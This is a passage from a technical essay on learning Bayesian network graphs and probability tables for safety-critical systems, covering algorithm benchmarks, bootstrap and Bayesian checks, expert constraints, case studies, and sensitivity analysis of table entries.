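Reducing the penalty to try to keep the arrow would also let in far more false arrows. At 1,000 records, *K* would have to fall to about 0.46 for the penalty to equal the expected gain. In a data set of 50 unrelated yes/no variables, about 90 of the 1,225 pairs would then pass by chance, compared with about 10 at the normal setting. It seems better to start with the hazard analysis, list the rare causes that could contribute to each hazard, and check each one separately. Deliberately collecting records of rare causes also helps a lot. With 200 defective machines and 200 sound ones, we would expect about 100 failures among the defective machines and 2 among the sound ones, a difference any reasonable test would detect.

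Real data also contain many rare causes. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tracked 71 types of corporate action and 11 items from the accounts of 2,901 American public companies over 31 quarters. Experts labelled which actions directly affect which items. The researchers planted artificial effects in the data and found that an action must occur about 752 times for a simple test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Forty of the 71 types of action were rarer than that, and they accounted for 132 of the 222 direct effects that the experts identified. The same test detected 80% of the direct effects in the quartile whose actions occurred most often and 31% in the quartile whose actions occurred least often.

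### Hybrid, exact and continuous methods

Hybrid algorithms combine the two families. The best-known, max-min hill-climbing (MMHC), first uses independence tests to decide which pairs of variables may be linked, then runs hill-climbing on those pairs only. This makes the search much smaller. But if a test wrongly rules out a pair, the second phase can't put the link back, no matter how much it would improve the score. MMHC therefore needs reliable tests as well as a suitable score. In the experiments with 16 networks, it was also sensitive to column order, by 0.26 on average.

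Exact algorithms, such as GOBNILP, are guaranteed to find the highest-scoring graph, sometimes subject to a limit on the number of parents. They are typically practical only for a few tens of variables. They prevent errors caused by an incomplete search but not errors caused by the score. For example, in a typical set of 1,000 machine records, the graph with the best BIC omits the arrow from the defect to the failure, and an exact algorithm will return that graph.

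Continuous-optimisation methods treat the whole problem as one of adjusting numbers smoothly. NOTEARS, the first widely used one, gives every possible arrow a weight and looks for the weights that predict each variable best from its parents. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert \mathbf{X}-\mathbf{X}W\rVert^2$$

where **X** is the table of *n* records and *W* the table of weights. A penalty discourages unnecessary arrows, and a constraint requires a smooth function of the weights to equal zero, which happens only when the graph has no cycles. The original method assumes numerical variables with linear effects. As Kitson and Constantinou note, it does not support categorical variables, so it could not learn the fire detector's tables directly.

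NOTEARS did very well in early tests, but *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that much of this success came from how researchers simulated the data. Squared error depends on the units of measurement. Suppose *B* equals *A* plus noise, and *A* and the noise each have variance 1. A variable with no parents contributes its whole variance to the error, so the correct graph, *A* → *B*, has an error of 1 + 1 = 2 and the reversed graph has an error of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The method picks the correct graph because its error is lower. Changing *A*'s units from centimetres to millimetres raises its variance to 100. The correct graph then has an error of 101 and the reversed graph 52, so the method reverses the arrow.

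In the usual simulations, each variable is computed from its parents with its own noise added, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. Reisach and colleagues generated data sets with 10 to 50 variables and found that, on average, more than 94% of directed paths led from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. They wrote a deliberately naive algorithm that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It did as well as NOTEARS and a similar method, GOLEM. After they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse, and neither it nor GOLEM recovered the true graph. In a real data set on proteins, only 57% of paths led from lower to higher variance, close to the 50% expected by chance. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) describes this as a general problem, in which a simulation ties the graph to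 an irrelevant statistic that an algorithm can exploit, and proposes a different way to generate test data.

### Accuracy on clean, noisy and real data

Researchers usually test an algorithm by taking a published network, generating artificial records from it and comparing the learned graph with the original. Several standard networks, including the lung disease network Asia, are purely synthetic, as *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes. The records therefore match the algorithm's assumptions unusually well.

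Even so, the algorithms make many mistakes. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, ran PC-Stable, Tabu-Stable and FGES (which searches over equivalence classes) on clean records from 26 discrete networks with 8 to 70 variables, mostly in samples of 10,000. The three algorithms' results, combined over many samples, included 80% of the true links and gave 77% of those the right direction, so they recovered only about six in ten of the true arrows correctly. Some of the wrong directions were unavoidable because of Markov equivalence.

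They also asked three large language models to propose arrows from the names and descriptions of the variables. The language models found only 60% of the true links but directed 96% of those correctly, and averaging the two sources gave a better F1 than either alone on 22 of the 26 networks. All the networks are published, so the language models might have memorized them. The experimenters disguised the variable names to reduce this risk, but another language model wrote the disguised descriptions after seeing the true network, so the descriptions could have revealed some of the true links. The gain may be smaller for a system that nobody has written about.

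Real records also contain errors and gaps. The largest study of how these affect discrete networks is still Constantinou, Liu and colleagues (2020), *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data*. They tested 15 algorithms on six networks, with up to 1,000,000 records. They used one clean setting and 15 in which they corrupted the data by marking 5% or 10% of values as missing, replacing values with wrong ones, merging two states of a variable, removing whole variables, or combining these. They learned about 10,000 graphs, which took seven months of computing time, and concluded that tests on clean data may overstate real performance by 10% to more than 50%. Score-based algorithms generally did better than constraint-based ones, but a graph with a higher score was not necessarily more accurate.

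These figures could still be too optimistic for safety applications. The experimenters removed values completely at random, whereas a sensor in a building is most likely to stop reporting during a fire.

*Finding Causality in Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis by Martin (2018), compared three data sets that met progressively fewer of the algorithms' assumptions: a simulated hospital network, a vehicle's on-board diagnostics and a bicycle-sharing scheme in Chicago. As fewer assumptions held, the learned networks predicted less accurately and matched an expert's graph less closely. On the data set for which Martin could not establish any of the assumptions, all the algorithms did equally badly. The three data sets also differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of the assumptions.

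Newer methods have raised the best scores without making them dependable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems, using 1,000 records for each data set. Some of the methods are pretrained, which means that their developers trained a neural network in advance on many simulated graphs so that it can propose a graph for new data. As a control, the researchers included a method that puts the variables in random order and regresses each one on those before it. Their F1 scores, which here count a link as correct only if its direction is right, included these:

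| Method | 1,000 purely synthetic systems | 100 systems modelled on real operations | 100 systems based on scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES (score-based) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

F1 slightly understates NOTEARS's performance, because on the synthetic systems the control's graphs needed about twice as many corrections. The change in ranking on real data is more worrying for assurance. Across 13 real data sets with published graphs, FoundCause fell to 0.21 and another pretrained method, CDFM, led with 0.39. The published graphs may contain errors, but the drop is too large to ignore. It is also hard to tell how much a pretrained method's score on simulated systems reflects their similarity to its training examples. A developer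 therefore can't use an algorithm's leaderboard rank as evidence that it has found the right graph for a particular system.

Results on the company data were similar. Jonnalagedda and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a pair with a direct effect above a pair without one, where guessing would score 0.5. Six discovery methods scored between 0.53 and 0.70, while a simple correlation between each action and later changes in the accounts scored 0.82. Part of that lead arose because some accounting items were more likely than others to be affected by any action. With this advantage removed, the correlation scored 0.64 and the best discovery method 0.58, a difference within the margin of error. The labels are expert opinions. The methods that need more computation ran only in restricted versions, so other versions might do better.

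Jonnalagedda and colleagues recommend measuring certain properties of the data before running any algorithm, because they cause trouble. These include extreme values, variables that nearly duplicate one another, and events that are rare or always happen together. For a safety-related network, the developer can start by counting the records that contain each hazardous cause. If only one machine in the data has a particular defect, the presence or absence of an arrow from that defect will be untrustworthy, whichever algorithm the developer uses.

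## Testing whether a learned graph can be trusted

Calculating an F1 score requires the true graph, which the developer of a real system does not have. The developer can still test whether the learned graph depends on a few records or an arbitrary choice in the software, test whether there was too little data, and ask people who know the system whether the graph makes sense. Each check can miss errors that the others would catch, and even together they miss some.

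### Learning again from resampled data

The bootstrap tests how much a graph depends on the particular records that the developer happened to collect. Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner (2013), in *Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks*, apply it to structure learning as follows:

1. From a data set of *N* records, draw *N* at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some records will appear several times and others not at all.
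2. Run the learning algorithm on the new data set.
3. Repeat this many times (they used 100) and note how often each feature appears in the learned graphs.

A feature can be an arrow, an ordering (one variable is an ancestor of another) or a pair of Markov neighbours (two variables that share a link or a child). Friedman and colleagues tested this on artificial datasets of 100 to 1,000 records, drawn from three known networks with 37, 76 and 100 variables. Features with a high frequency were rarely false, and most errors were omissions. Orderings and Markov neighbours were more reliable than individual arrows.

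The right cut-off depended on the network. For a patient-monitoring network, a cut-off of 80% let in few false features and kept a reasonable number of true ones. For a network about newsgroup messages, 80% left hardly any features, and 65% worked better. A developer who doesn't know the true graph can't tune the cut-off this way.

The number of resamples matters too. *Causal Discovery of Radiation Response Mechanisms in Human Cells* (2026) kept links that appeared in at least 5 of 10 resamples. A link that appears in all 10 could easily appear in only 75% or so of a much larger number. The paper treats even its most frequent links as hypotheses that need to be tested by experiment.

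Friedman and colleagues note that confidence in a feature can mean either how likely it is to be true or how strongly a particular technique supports it. Bootstrap frequencies directly measure only the second. *CaSPECT* (2026) proves that, with enough records, PC's frequencies approach 100% for real links and 0% for false ones, but the proof assumes faithfulness and no missing common causes. The welding that sets off both the flame sensor and the smoke sensor is a missing common cause. In 1,000 typical records, an arrow between the sensors raises the log-likelihood by about 69 and the BIC penalty by only 7. The arrow will therefore appear in practically every resample, although neither sensor affects the other.

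Resampling the rows also leaves the columns in the same order. *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms* gives an example from the Asia lung disease network. With 10,000 records and the columns in alphabetical order, hill-climbing points one early arrow the wrong way and later adds a false arrow from lung cancer to tuberculosis. Most resamples would presumably repeat these errors.

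The remedy is to shuffle the columns as well. In the same experiments, the researchers shuffled each data set's rows, columns and variable names 25 times. Once they excluded data with duplicate columns, Tabu-Stable's accuracy did not vary, but its average F1 was only 0.53.

### Averaging over many graphs

A Bayesian developer can consider every graph at once, weighting each by its probability given the data. Friedman and Koller (2013), in *Being Bayesian about Network Structure*, write the probability of a feature *f* as

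$$P(f\mid D)=\sum_{G}P(G\mid D)\,f(G)$$

where *f*(*G*) is 1 if graph *G* has the feature and 0 if it does not.

The difference from the bootstrap is clearest for rare causes, such as the manufacturing defect that raises a machine's chance of failure from 1% to 50%. The table assumes 1,000 records that include at most one defective machine and 10 failures among the sound ones. It compares bootstrap frequencies, using BIC, with an average over two graphs, one with an arrow from the defect to the failure and one without. The average treats all failure rates as equally likely before seeing the data, and gives the arrow a starting probability of either 50% or 1%.

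| Defective machines in the data | Bootstrap frequency of the arrow | Average, starting at 50% | Average, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 1% |
| One, which did not fail | 0% | 34% | 0.5% |
| One, which failed | 63% | 98% | 31% |

The bootstrap's 0% looks like firm evidence against an arrow that is real. When the data include no defective machine, averaging returns the starting probability, which is correct because the data have no bearing on the question. The 63% is only the chance that a resample includes one particular record. With two defective machines that both failed, the frequency would be 86%, enough to pass an 80% cut-off.

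In the last row, though, the average depends heavily on the prior over graphs. Friedman and Koller explain that developers usually pay little attention to this prior because, unlike the rest of the calculation, it does not grow with the data. For a rare cause, there may never be enough data to outweigh the prior.

A large network has too many possible graphs to sum over, so software samples them with a random walk that should visit each graph in proportion to its probability. On the patient-monitoring network, Friedman and Koller found that some features had a probability near 1 in one run and near 0 in another, apparently because each walk had got stuck among similar graphs. When they instead used walks over orderings of the variables and computed the exact sum over all the graphs that fit each ordering, runs from different starting points agreed closely.

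*Partial Order MCMC for Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks* (2012) reports that this method can get stuck too, and *Computing Posterior Probabilities of Structural Features in Bayesian Networks* (2012) notes that it favours graphs that fit many orderings. For example, with a fire and four sensors, the graph with an arrow from the fire to each sensor fits 24 orderings of the variables, while a single chain through all five fits only one.

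*Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) reports a check of such probabilities against 12 simulated graphs with 25 variables each. Among links with a probability above 80%, the average probability was 99%, but only 93.6% were real. About one in 16 was false, instead of the one in 100 implied by the average probability. The developer's assumptions are easiest to satisfy on simulated data like these.

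### Agreement between algorithms

*Robot Pouring* (2025) investigates why a robot spills what it pours. The researchers learned a graph with PC and kept the links that appeared in more than half of the resamples. Every link they kept appeared in more than 75%. Four other algorithms then produced the same structure, so the graph is unlikely to be a quirk of PC's search. However, all four used the same statistical test, so they would probably all miss a dependence that the test can't detect.

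Agreement between PC and hill-climbing is more convincing because the two algorithms make different kinds of error. But both would still link the two sensors that welding sets off at the same time.

Combining several learned graphs into one doesn't remove such errors either. Martin found that an average network was no better than single networks on simulated data that met all the assumptions. It was better on real data that partly met them, but it did not help where Martin could not establish that any of them held.

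### Recovering a known network

Friedman and colleagues also describe a parametric bootstrap, in which the developer generates artificial records from the learned network and runs the algorithm on them. This tests whether the algorithm could find the network, if it were the true one, from as many records as the developer has. If it could not, the developer has too few records or an unsuitable algorithm, and little reason to trust the original graph.

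*Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms* compares BIC scores for 17 published networks, averaged over samples of 100 to 100,000 records. For nine of them, the true graph scored worse than a graph with no arrows. One of the nine, a network about mildew in wheat, needs 540,150 numbers in its tables, so its BIC penalty is very large. Even a search that always found the best-scoring graph would choose a different one until there were far more records.

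Success is weaker evidence, because if the learned network lacks the arrow from the defect to the failure, the artificial records will lack that dependence too, and the algorithm will recover the incomplete network. The developer can learn more by adding the suspected arrow before generating the records and checking whether the algorithm finds it. In the earlier calculation, BIC favoured the defect's arrow in about 30% of data sets with 1,000 records and 94% of those with 10,000. The arrow's absence from the learned graph therefore means little with 1,000 records, but with 10,000 it is fairly strong evidence that the defect has no effect as large as the simulated one. To make the test realistic, the developer should give the artificial records the same gaps and errors as the real ones.

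### Expert constraints and the loss of an independent check

Most algorithms can accept constraints from experts. An expert can require an arrow, forbid one or put the variables in order, so that no arrow runs from a later variable to an earlier one. These constraints can prevent mistakes. The false arrow from lung cancer to tuberculosis arose from a direction that could not be determined from the data at that point in the search, and an ordering based on medical knowledge would have set that direction correctly.

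The objection is that imposing an expert's belief on the graph removes an independent check on that belief. If the expert requires an arrow, finding it in the learned graph is no evidence that it belongs there. Forbidding an arrow can be worse. For example, an engineer who knows that the flame and smoke sensors are separate devices might forbid any link between them. If welding can trigger both, the network would then overestimate the probability of fire and set off the extinguishers too readily.

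This seems to be a good argument against imposing everything the experts believe, but not against all constraints. A manufacturing defect exists before the machine fails, so it is safe to forbid an arrow from the failure to the defect. Whether two sensors are independent should be tested with the data. The developer can learn the graph with and without constraints, then investigate every constraint that the unconstrained graph violates. It also helps to leave some well-established relationships out of the constraints and check whether the algorithm finds them.

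Expert review has a similar problem if the reviewers also built the network. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, call this criterion contamination and note that experts very rarely disagree with their own judgement. They recommend having one group of experts build the network and another check it.

Their framework borrows seven kinds of validity from psychological testing. They wrote it for networks built by experts without data, such as their own model of passenger processing at Australian airports, but most of it can be adapted to a learned graph:

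| Validity | Question about an expert-built network | Adapted to a learned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does it fit into existing research? | Which dependences known from similar systems should it contain? |
| Face | Does it look as experts expect? | Do experts who supplied no constraints find its arrows and its missing arrows plausible? |
| Content | Does it include all the relevant factors and relationships, and no others? | Does every cause in the hazard analysis have a variable and enough records? |
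| Concurrent | Does part of it match part of a related network? | Does that part look the same when the algorithm learns from another site's records? |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Does it resemble a graph that experts drew without seeing it? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of different systems? | Can experts tell it from copies with altered arrows? |
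| Predictive | Does it behave like the real system? | Does the finished network predict new records? |

The test with altered copies is probably the most useful addition, because people can find a reason for almost any arrow. If reviewers approve the altered graphs as readily as the learned one, their approval is weak evidence that the learned graph is correct.

### Language models as a source of arrows

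A language model can also propose arrows or constraints. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) describes one way to evaluate these proposals. The model answers yes or no for each ordered pair of variables, and the researchers build a graph from the yes answers and count its differences from a published one. They also check whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. One measure of confidence is the figure the model reports, and another is the share of reworded prompts that lead to the same answer. Because the model judges each pair separately, the graph may contain cycles, which a Bayesian network can't have.

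Comparing a model's graph with a published one cannot by itself show whether the graph came from reasoning or memory. Kitson and Constantinou disguised the variable names, but this does not fully rule out memorization. A better test would compare the model's accuracy on well-known networks with its accuracy on networks that are unpublished or appeared after its training. A large drop would suggest memorization. The model's confidence should be tested the same way, since it could be well calibrated on famous networks and overconfident about a company's own machinery.

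Even without memorization, a language model is not fully independent of the experts, because it was trained on much of the literature they learned from. If the experts say that two sensors fail independently and the model's output agrees, both may be based on the same source.

### A hazard analysis compared with hospital records

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning*, used a learned graph to check experts' beliefs. They studied patients who take beta-blockers and then have chest surgery. Stopping the drug raises the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke.

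The researchers began with SHARD, a method related to HAZOP from the chemical industry. Analysts apply a list of guidewords (omission, commission, early, late, incorrect) to each step of a process and ask what could go wrong. One possible omission was that a nurse decides not to give the beta-blocker because an epidural has lowered the patient's blood pressure.

They then learned a graph of six variables from 7,202 hospital encounters. It linked both epidurals and low blood pressure to whether the patient received the drug after surgery, but it did not link epidurals to low blood pressure. The researchers first suspected that other drugs were keeping some patients' blood pressure up. They reclassified those patients as having low blood pressure, but the graph stayed the same. Next they examined the order of events for 141 patients with epidurals and found that 88 of them had low blood pressure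 directly after the epidural. The data for the graph included only one blood pressure reading per patient, the first after 6 a.m. on the day after surgery, which could easily miss a temporary drop.

The disagreement between the hazard analysis and the graph thus revealed a problem with the measurements. The researchers would probably have missed it if they had required an arrow from epidurals to low blood pressure. They then concluded that epidurals were not the cause of low blood pressure in this setting and left them out of the safety argument. This step is harder to accept, because they had themselves attributed the missing link to the timing of the readings, and because none of the 141 patients had both taken beta-blockers beforehand and had chest surgery, the combination the hazard concerns. It would have been safer to keep epidurals as a cause and collect better data.

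The graph was also sensitive to the weight of the prior, and tended to gain arrows as the weight increased. Jia and colleagues warn against reading the arrows as causal, but they also report that giving beta-blockers after surgery reduces the probability of atrial fibrillation from 60% to 49%. The network supports only a comparison between patients who received the drug and those who did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

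### Fixing the graph from knowledge

Developers can also decide not to learn the graph. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, built a Bayesian network to monitor an unmanned aircraft as it taxis. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a controller uses that estimate to steer. The Bayesian network has a copy of its variables for each time step, and calculates the probability that the aircraft is really within 2 metres of the runway's centreline. If the probability that it is further out reaches 30%, the monitor treats taxiing as unsafe.

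Asaadi and colleagues drew the graph from their knowledge of how the system works and learned only the probabilities, from simulated taxi runs. They argue that structure learning can have more than one solution, or none that the data can identify, especially when data are limited. With a fixed graph, the developer can justify each arrow by referring to part of the system. For example, the position estimate at one moment affects the aircraft's position at the next because the controller acts on the estimate. One arrow runs from the camera image to the true position, although physically the position determines the image, which is acceptable in a network used only to interpret observations.

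They tested the monitor in simulated conditions that were new to both it and the neural network. In the hardest test, a neural network trained in clear weather estimated the aircraft's position at midday under an overcast sky. Its estimates revealed only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the centreline. The Bayesian network detected 99% of them, but raised a false alarm in 20% of the safe cases.

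These results are evidence for the graph and the probabilities together. The tests did not include a rival graph. A graph based on engineering knowledge can still lack a dependence that nobody thought of, as the fire detector's graph did. The developer should therefore use records from new taxi runs to check the independences that the graph assumes, as it would for a learned graph.

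## How accurate the learned probabilities are and when errors matter

Once the graph is settled, each entry in its tables needs a probability. Any probability learned from data will be at least slightly wrong, so the developer has to find out how large the error could be and how large an error would change what the system does.

### Counting records, row by row

Counting, the method that gave the flame sensor its entry of 0.90, divides the number of records with a given parent combination and state by the number with that parent combination:

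$$\hat\theta_{ijk}=\frac{N_{ijk}}{N_{ij}}$$

Maximum-likelihood learning chooses the probability tables that make the data most probable. Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson (2021), in *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package*, write the likelihood as a product of powers of the table entries, which splits into a separate factor for each row. Each row can therefore be estimated separately, which makes learning fast, but a row with few records is estimated from those records alone.

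Extra parents spread the records over more rows, as in the ten-sensor graph with the fire last. If 1,000 monthly records show whether pumps fail or keep running, and the parents are load, temperature and wear, each low, medium or high, the table has 27 rows with an average of 37 records each. A fourth three-level parent would make it 81 rows. But even with three parents, if each is high 16% of the time, independently of the others, only about 4 records have all three high, and failure is probably most likely in that row.

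### Four records and no failures

Suppose that none of those 4 records shows a failure. Counting gives a failure probability of 0. Most developers would add a prior, usually a Dirichlet distribution, which acts like a set of imaginary records. If the prior adds α records to each entry, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{N_{ijk}+\alpha_{ijk}}{N_{ij}+\alpha_{ij}}$$

where α*ᵢⱼ* is the total for the row. The BDeu prior spreads a weight chosen by the developer evenly over the whole table. This table has 54 entries (27 rows of two states), so a weight of 1 adds 1/54 of a record to each.

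| Method | Records added to each entry | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0 | 0 |
| BDeu, weight 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| BDeu, weight 10 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| One added count per state | 1 | 0.17 |
| Default in bnmonitor | 2 | 0.25 |

Every line uses the same data, yet the highest estimate is more than 50 times the lowest non-zero one. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which four months without a failure would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05 gives about 0.53, so four records constrain the rate only weakly.

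A Bayesian interval can hide this. With a BDeu weight of 1, the posterior puts 95% of its probability on failure rates below about 1%. Such a small prior count assumes that the row's failure rate is almost certainly very close to 0 or 1, and four months without a failure practically rule out values near 1. A developer who reports a Bayesian interval for a sparse row should therefore also report the prior, and preferably the exact bound.

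To bring the exact bound below 1%, the developer would need 299 failure-free records with load, temperature and wear all high. At the present mix of conditions, that would mean collecting about 73,000 records in total. Deliberately running some worn pumps at high temperature and load would be cheaper. Merging states would also put more records in each row, but it could combine the dangerous conditions with harmless ones.

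### Filling gaps with expectation-maximisation

Estimating probabilities by counting requires complete records. When values are missing, developers commonly use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the missing values and counting again. Suppose staff inspected 100 of 200 machines for a casting flaw. They found 20 flawed machines, of which 10 later failed, and 80 sound ones, of which 4 failed. Nobody inspected the other 100, and 28 of those failed.

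1. The inspected machines supply starting values: 20% of machines are flawed, and the failure rate is 50% for flawed machines and 5% for sound ones.
2. In the expectation step, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each uninspected machine was flawed. It is 71% for those that failed and 12% for those that did not. The 28 failures therefore count as 20 flawed machines and 8 sound ones, and the 72 survivors as about 8.4 flawed and 63.6 sound.
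3. In the maximisation step, the algorithm counts again with these fractions included. There are now 48.4 flawed machines with 30 failures, so their estimated failure rate rises to 62%.
4. The algorithm repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. Here the second round changes nothing, but a larger network may need many rounds.

No round of EM makes the observed data less probable, but EM can stop at tables that are not the best available, so developers usually run it from several starting points. The result also looks better supported than it is, because only 10 of the 30 failures among flawed machines were observed as such and EM inferred the other 20. An interval based on 30 failures among 48 machines would therefore be too narrow.

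In its usual form, EM also assumes that, given the recorded values, whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. If staff skipped obviously sound machines, most of the 28 failures had some other cause, but EM would still attribute 20 of them to flawed machines.

### Why a learned zero is permanent

Inference multiplies table entries, so other evidence can't outweigh a zero. Suppose the smoke sensor reported in all 4 recorded fires, so counting gave a probability of 0 that it stays silent during a fire. If the flame sensor reports and the smoke sensor is silent, the product for a fire is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0 = 0, and the network rules out a fire. With the original tables, the probability of a fire was 31%. The result would still be 0 if ten more flame sensors all reported. If the tables also give these readings a probability of 0 without a fire, the software has to divide zero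 by zero.

New training records could correct a mistaken 0 or 1, but a learned network does not change in service. The developer should list every 0 and 1 in the finished tables before release. Some will be right, such as a zero probability that a pump runs without power. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) describes SamIam, a sensitivity analysis tool that lets users lock such entries so that the analysis doesn't change them. If a zero means only that the event has not been observed yet, the developer should replace it with a small positive value and justify its size.

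### System C: an interval and a limit

Douthwaite combines an interval for a learned probability with a limit on how wrong it may be. The example is System C, an invented medical system that diagnoses critically ill patients and can give them drugs. Of 100 patient records, 33 showed a certain condition and 67 did not, so the learned probability of not having the condition is 67%. For a proportion *p* found in *n* records, the Wilson interval is

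$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For System C this gives 57.3% to 75.4%. At 99.9% confidence, which Douthwaite suggests for the most critical variables, it gives 50.5% to 80.1%. The formula is an approximation and can be too optimistic for very sparse rows. For 0 failures in 4 records, the one-sided 95% version gives an upper limit of 40%, well below the exact 53%.

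Douthwaite uses a method from Chan and Darwiche's *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011) to show that System C's treatment output meets its requirement as long as the learned probability stays between 50% and 81%. The 95% interval for that probability is well inside this range, and the 99.9% interval just fits.

The method rests on a theorem about odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). If *x* is a table entry for a two-state variable and *q* is any output of the network, then

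$$\left|\ln\frac{\text{new odds of }q}{\text{old odds of }q}\right|\;\le\;\left|\ln\frac{\text{new odds of }x}{\text{old odds of }x}\right|$$

In any network, an error that doubles the odds of one entry can at most double or halve the odds of any output.

The upper and lower limits on an output need separate checks. In an example from Chan and Darwiche, an output of 90% must stay between 85% and 95%. Keeping it below 95% allows the odds of an entry to change by a factor of 2.11, but keeping it above 85% allows a factor of only 1.59. An entry of 67% can therefore vary from 49% to 81% under the upper limit, but only from 56% to 76% under the lower limit. System C's range is almost the same as the wider of these. If its requirement is also the same as in the example, that range ensures only that the output stays below 95%. The 95% interval would still satisfy both limits, but the 99% interval,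 54.2% to 77.7%, would not.

An interval also assumes that one constant rate applies to all the records in a row. The bnmonitor package checks this by predicting each record in the row from the earlier ones and comparing how surprising the results were with how surprising they should have been. A standardised score beyond ±1.96 is suspicious. Leonelli and colleagues tried the check on a network learned from 392 medical records. The predictions of a diabetes test were poor for women with low glucose and a high body mass index, and accurate for the other three parent combinations. The score needs a reasonably large sample, so it would reveal little about a row with four records.

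### The effect of one entry on one output

The odds theorem has to cover the worst possible network, so its limits are often stricter than necessary for a particular network. The developer can calculate the exact effect of an entry in that network.

Call the entry *x*. When *x* changes, the rest of its row must change too, so that the row still adds up to 1. The usual rule, proportional covariation, multiplies each of the other entries by (1 − *x*)/(1 − *x*₀), where *x*₀ is the original value of *x*. In the product formula, each full combination of values uses just one entry from each table. Its probability therefore either does not depend on *x* or changes with it along a straight line, and a sum of such terms is again a straight line. This applies both to the probability of the evidence and to the probability of the output together with the evidence. Dividing the second by the first gives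 the sensitivity function:

$$f(x)=P(\text{output}\mid\text{evidence})=\frac{ax+b}{cx+d}$$

In the fire detector, let *x* be the probability that the flame sensor reports a fire. With smoke reported and no flame, the probability of fire is

$$f(x)=\frac{0.08(1-x)}{0.08(1-x)+0.0855}$$

At the learned value of *x* = 0.90, this is 8.6%, and it reaches the alarm threshold of 20% only when *x* falls to 0.733. The 95% Wilson interval for 45 reports in 50 fires is 78.6% to 95.7%, all above 0.733, so sampling error in this entry would probably not change the decision. But the interval covers only the error from having few records, and the correct value for the building with mostly smouldering fires is 30%, far below it.

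The slope of the function at the learned value, ignoring its sign, is the sensitivity value:

$$|f'(x_0)|=\frac{|ad-bc|}{(cx_0+d)^2}$$

The sensitivity value here is 0.78. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2023), in *The YODO algorithm*, give a rule of thumb that entries with a value above 1 may need further investigation. They also explain that a low value does not show an entry is safe, because the curve may become steep close to the learned value, and a small shift in the entry can still change which outcome is most likely. A developer can instead calculate the range of values over which the decision stays the same, which for the silent alarm is 73.3% to 100%. Their algorithm finds the slopes for all entries in a single pass, and they ran it on networks with up to 100,000 parameters.

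Tools can also work backwards from a desired output to the changes that would produce it. The diabetes network gave a 38% probability of a positive test for women with high blood pressure, and Leonelli and colleagues supposed that it should be at least 40%. The software found five changes, each of which would achieve this alone. One was to reduce the share of women with low glucose from 48.7% to 44.1%. The lower share is inside the 95% interval for 392 records, so an output of 40% is consistent with the data. The technique is therefore useful for judging whether an unexpected output really conflicts with the experts' view. Editing the table to get the expected answer is riskier, because the entry no longer reflects the data alone. Chan and Darwiche also warn that a change made to meet one requirement may violate another.

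### Do small errors matter?

Douthwaite describes a "common wisdom" that small errors in the tables hardly affect the output, so developers need not spend much effort on the accuracy of each entry. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013), about a medical network, similarly argues that in most decision problems, refining numbers that are already reasonably precise has little effect on the decisions. A 1996 experiment by Pradhan and others also found diagnostic networks to be robust. The extinguisher scores discussed earlier fit this view, because waiting was the best action at any probability of fire between 1% and 72.5%.

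Chan and Darwiche found counterexamples in a small network about a fire alarm. In one, somebody reports that people are leaving the building, but there is no smoke. The network gives a 50% probability that someone tampered with the alarm. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 2% to 3.6% brings this to 65%, and so does lowering the probability of a false report from 1% to 0.47%. In a more extreme case, lowering a parameter from almost 0 to exactly 0, a change too small to measure, takes an output from 50% to 0.

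Changes of this size are well within the sampling error of a learned table. If the 2% came from 2 cases in 100 records, its 95% Wilson interval would be 0.6% to 7.0%, and the probability of tampering could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. System C also had 100 records, but its entry was near 50%, so by the same theorem, errors within its 95% interval can change the odds by a factor of at most about 1.5.

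The two positions are compatible. For very small changes, the theorem becomes a limit on the slope:

$$\left|\frac{dq}{dx}\right|\le\frac{q(1-q)}{x(1-x)}$$

The limit is low when the output *q* is close to 0 or 1, and high when the entry *x* is close to 0 or 1. Chan and Darwiche think this explains some of the earlier results, because the experiment confirmed robustness for outputs of 90% or more. The table shows how far an entry can move while the output is guaranteed to stay within five percentage points of its original value. The last column shows roughly how many records the row needs for a 95% interval that fits within the stricter range.

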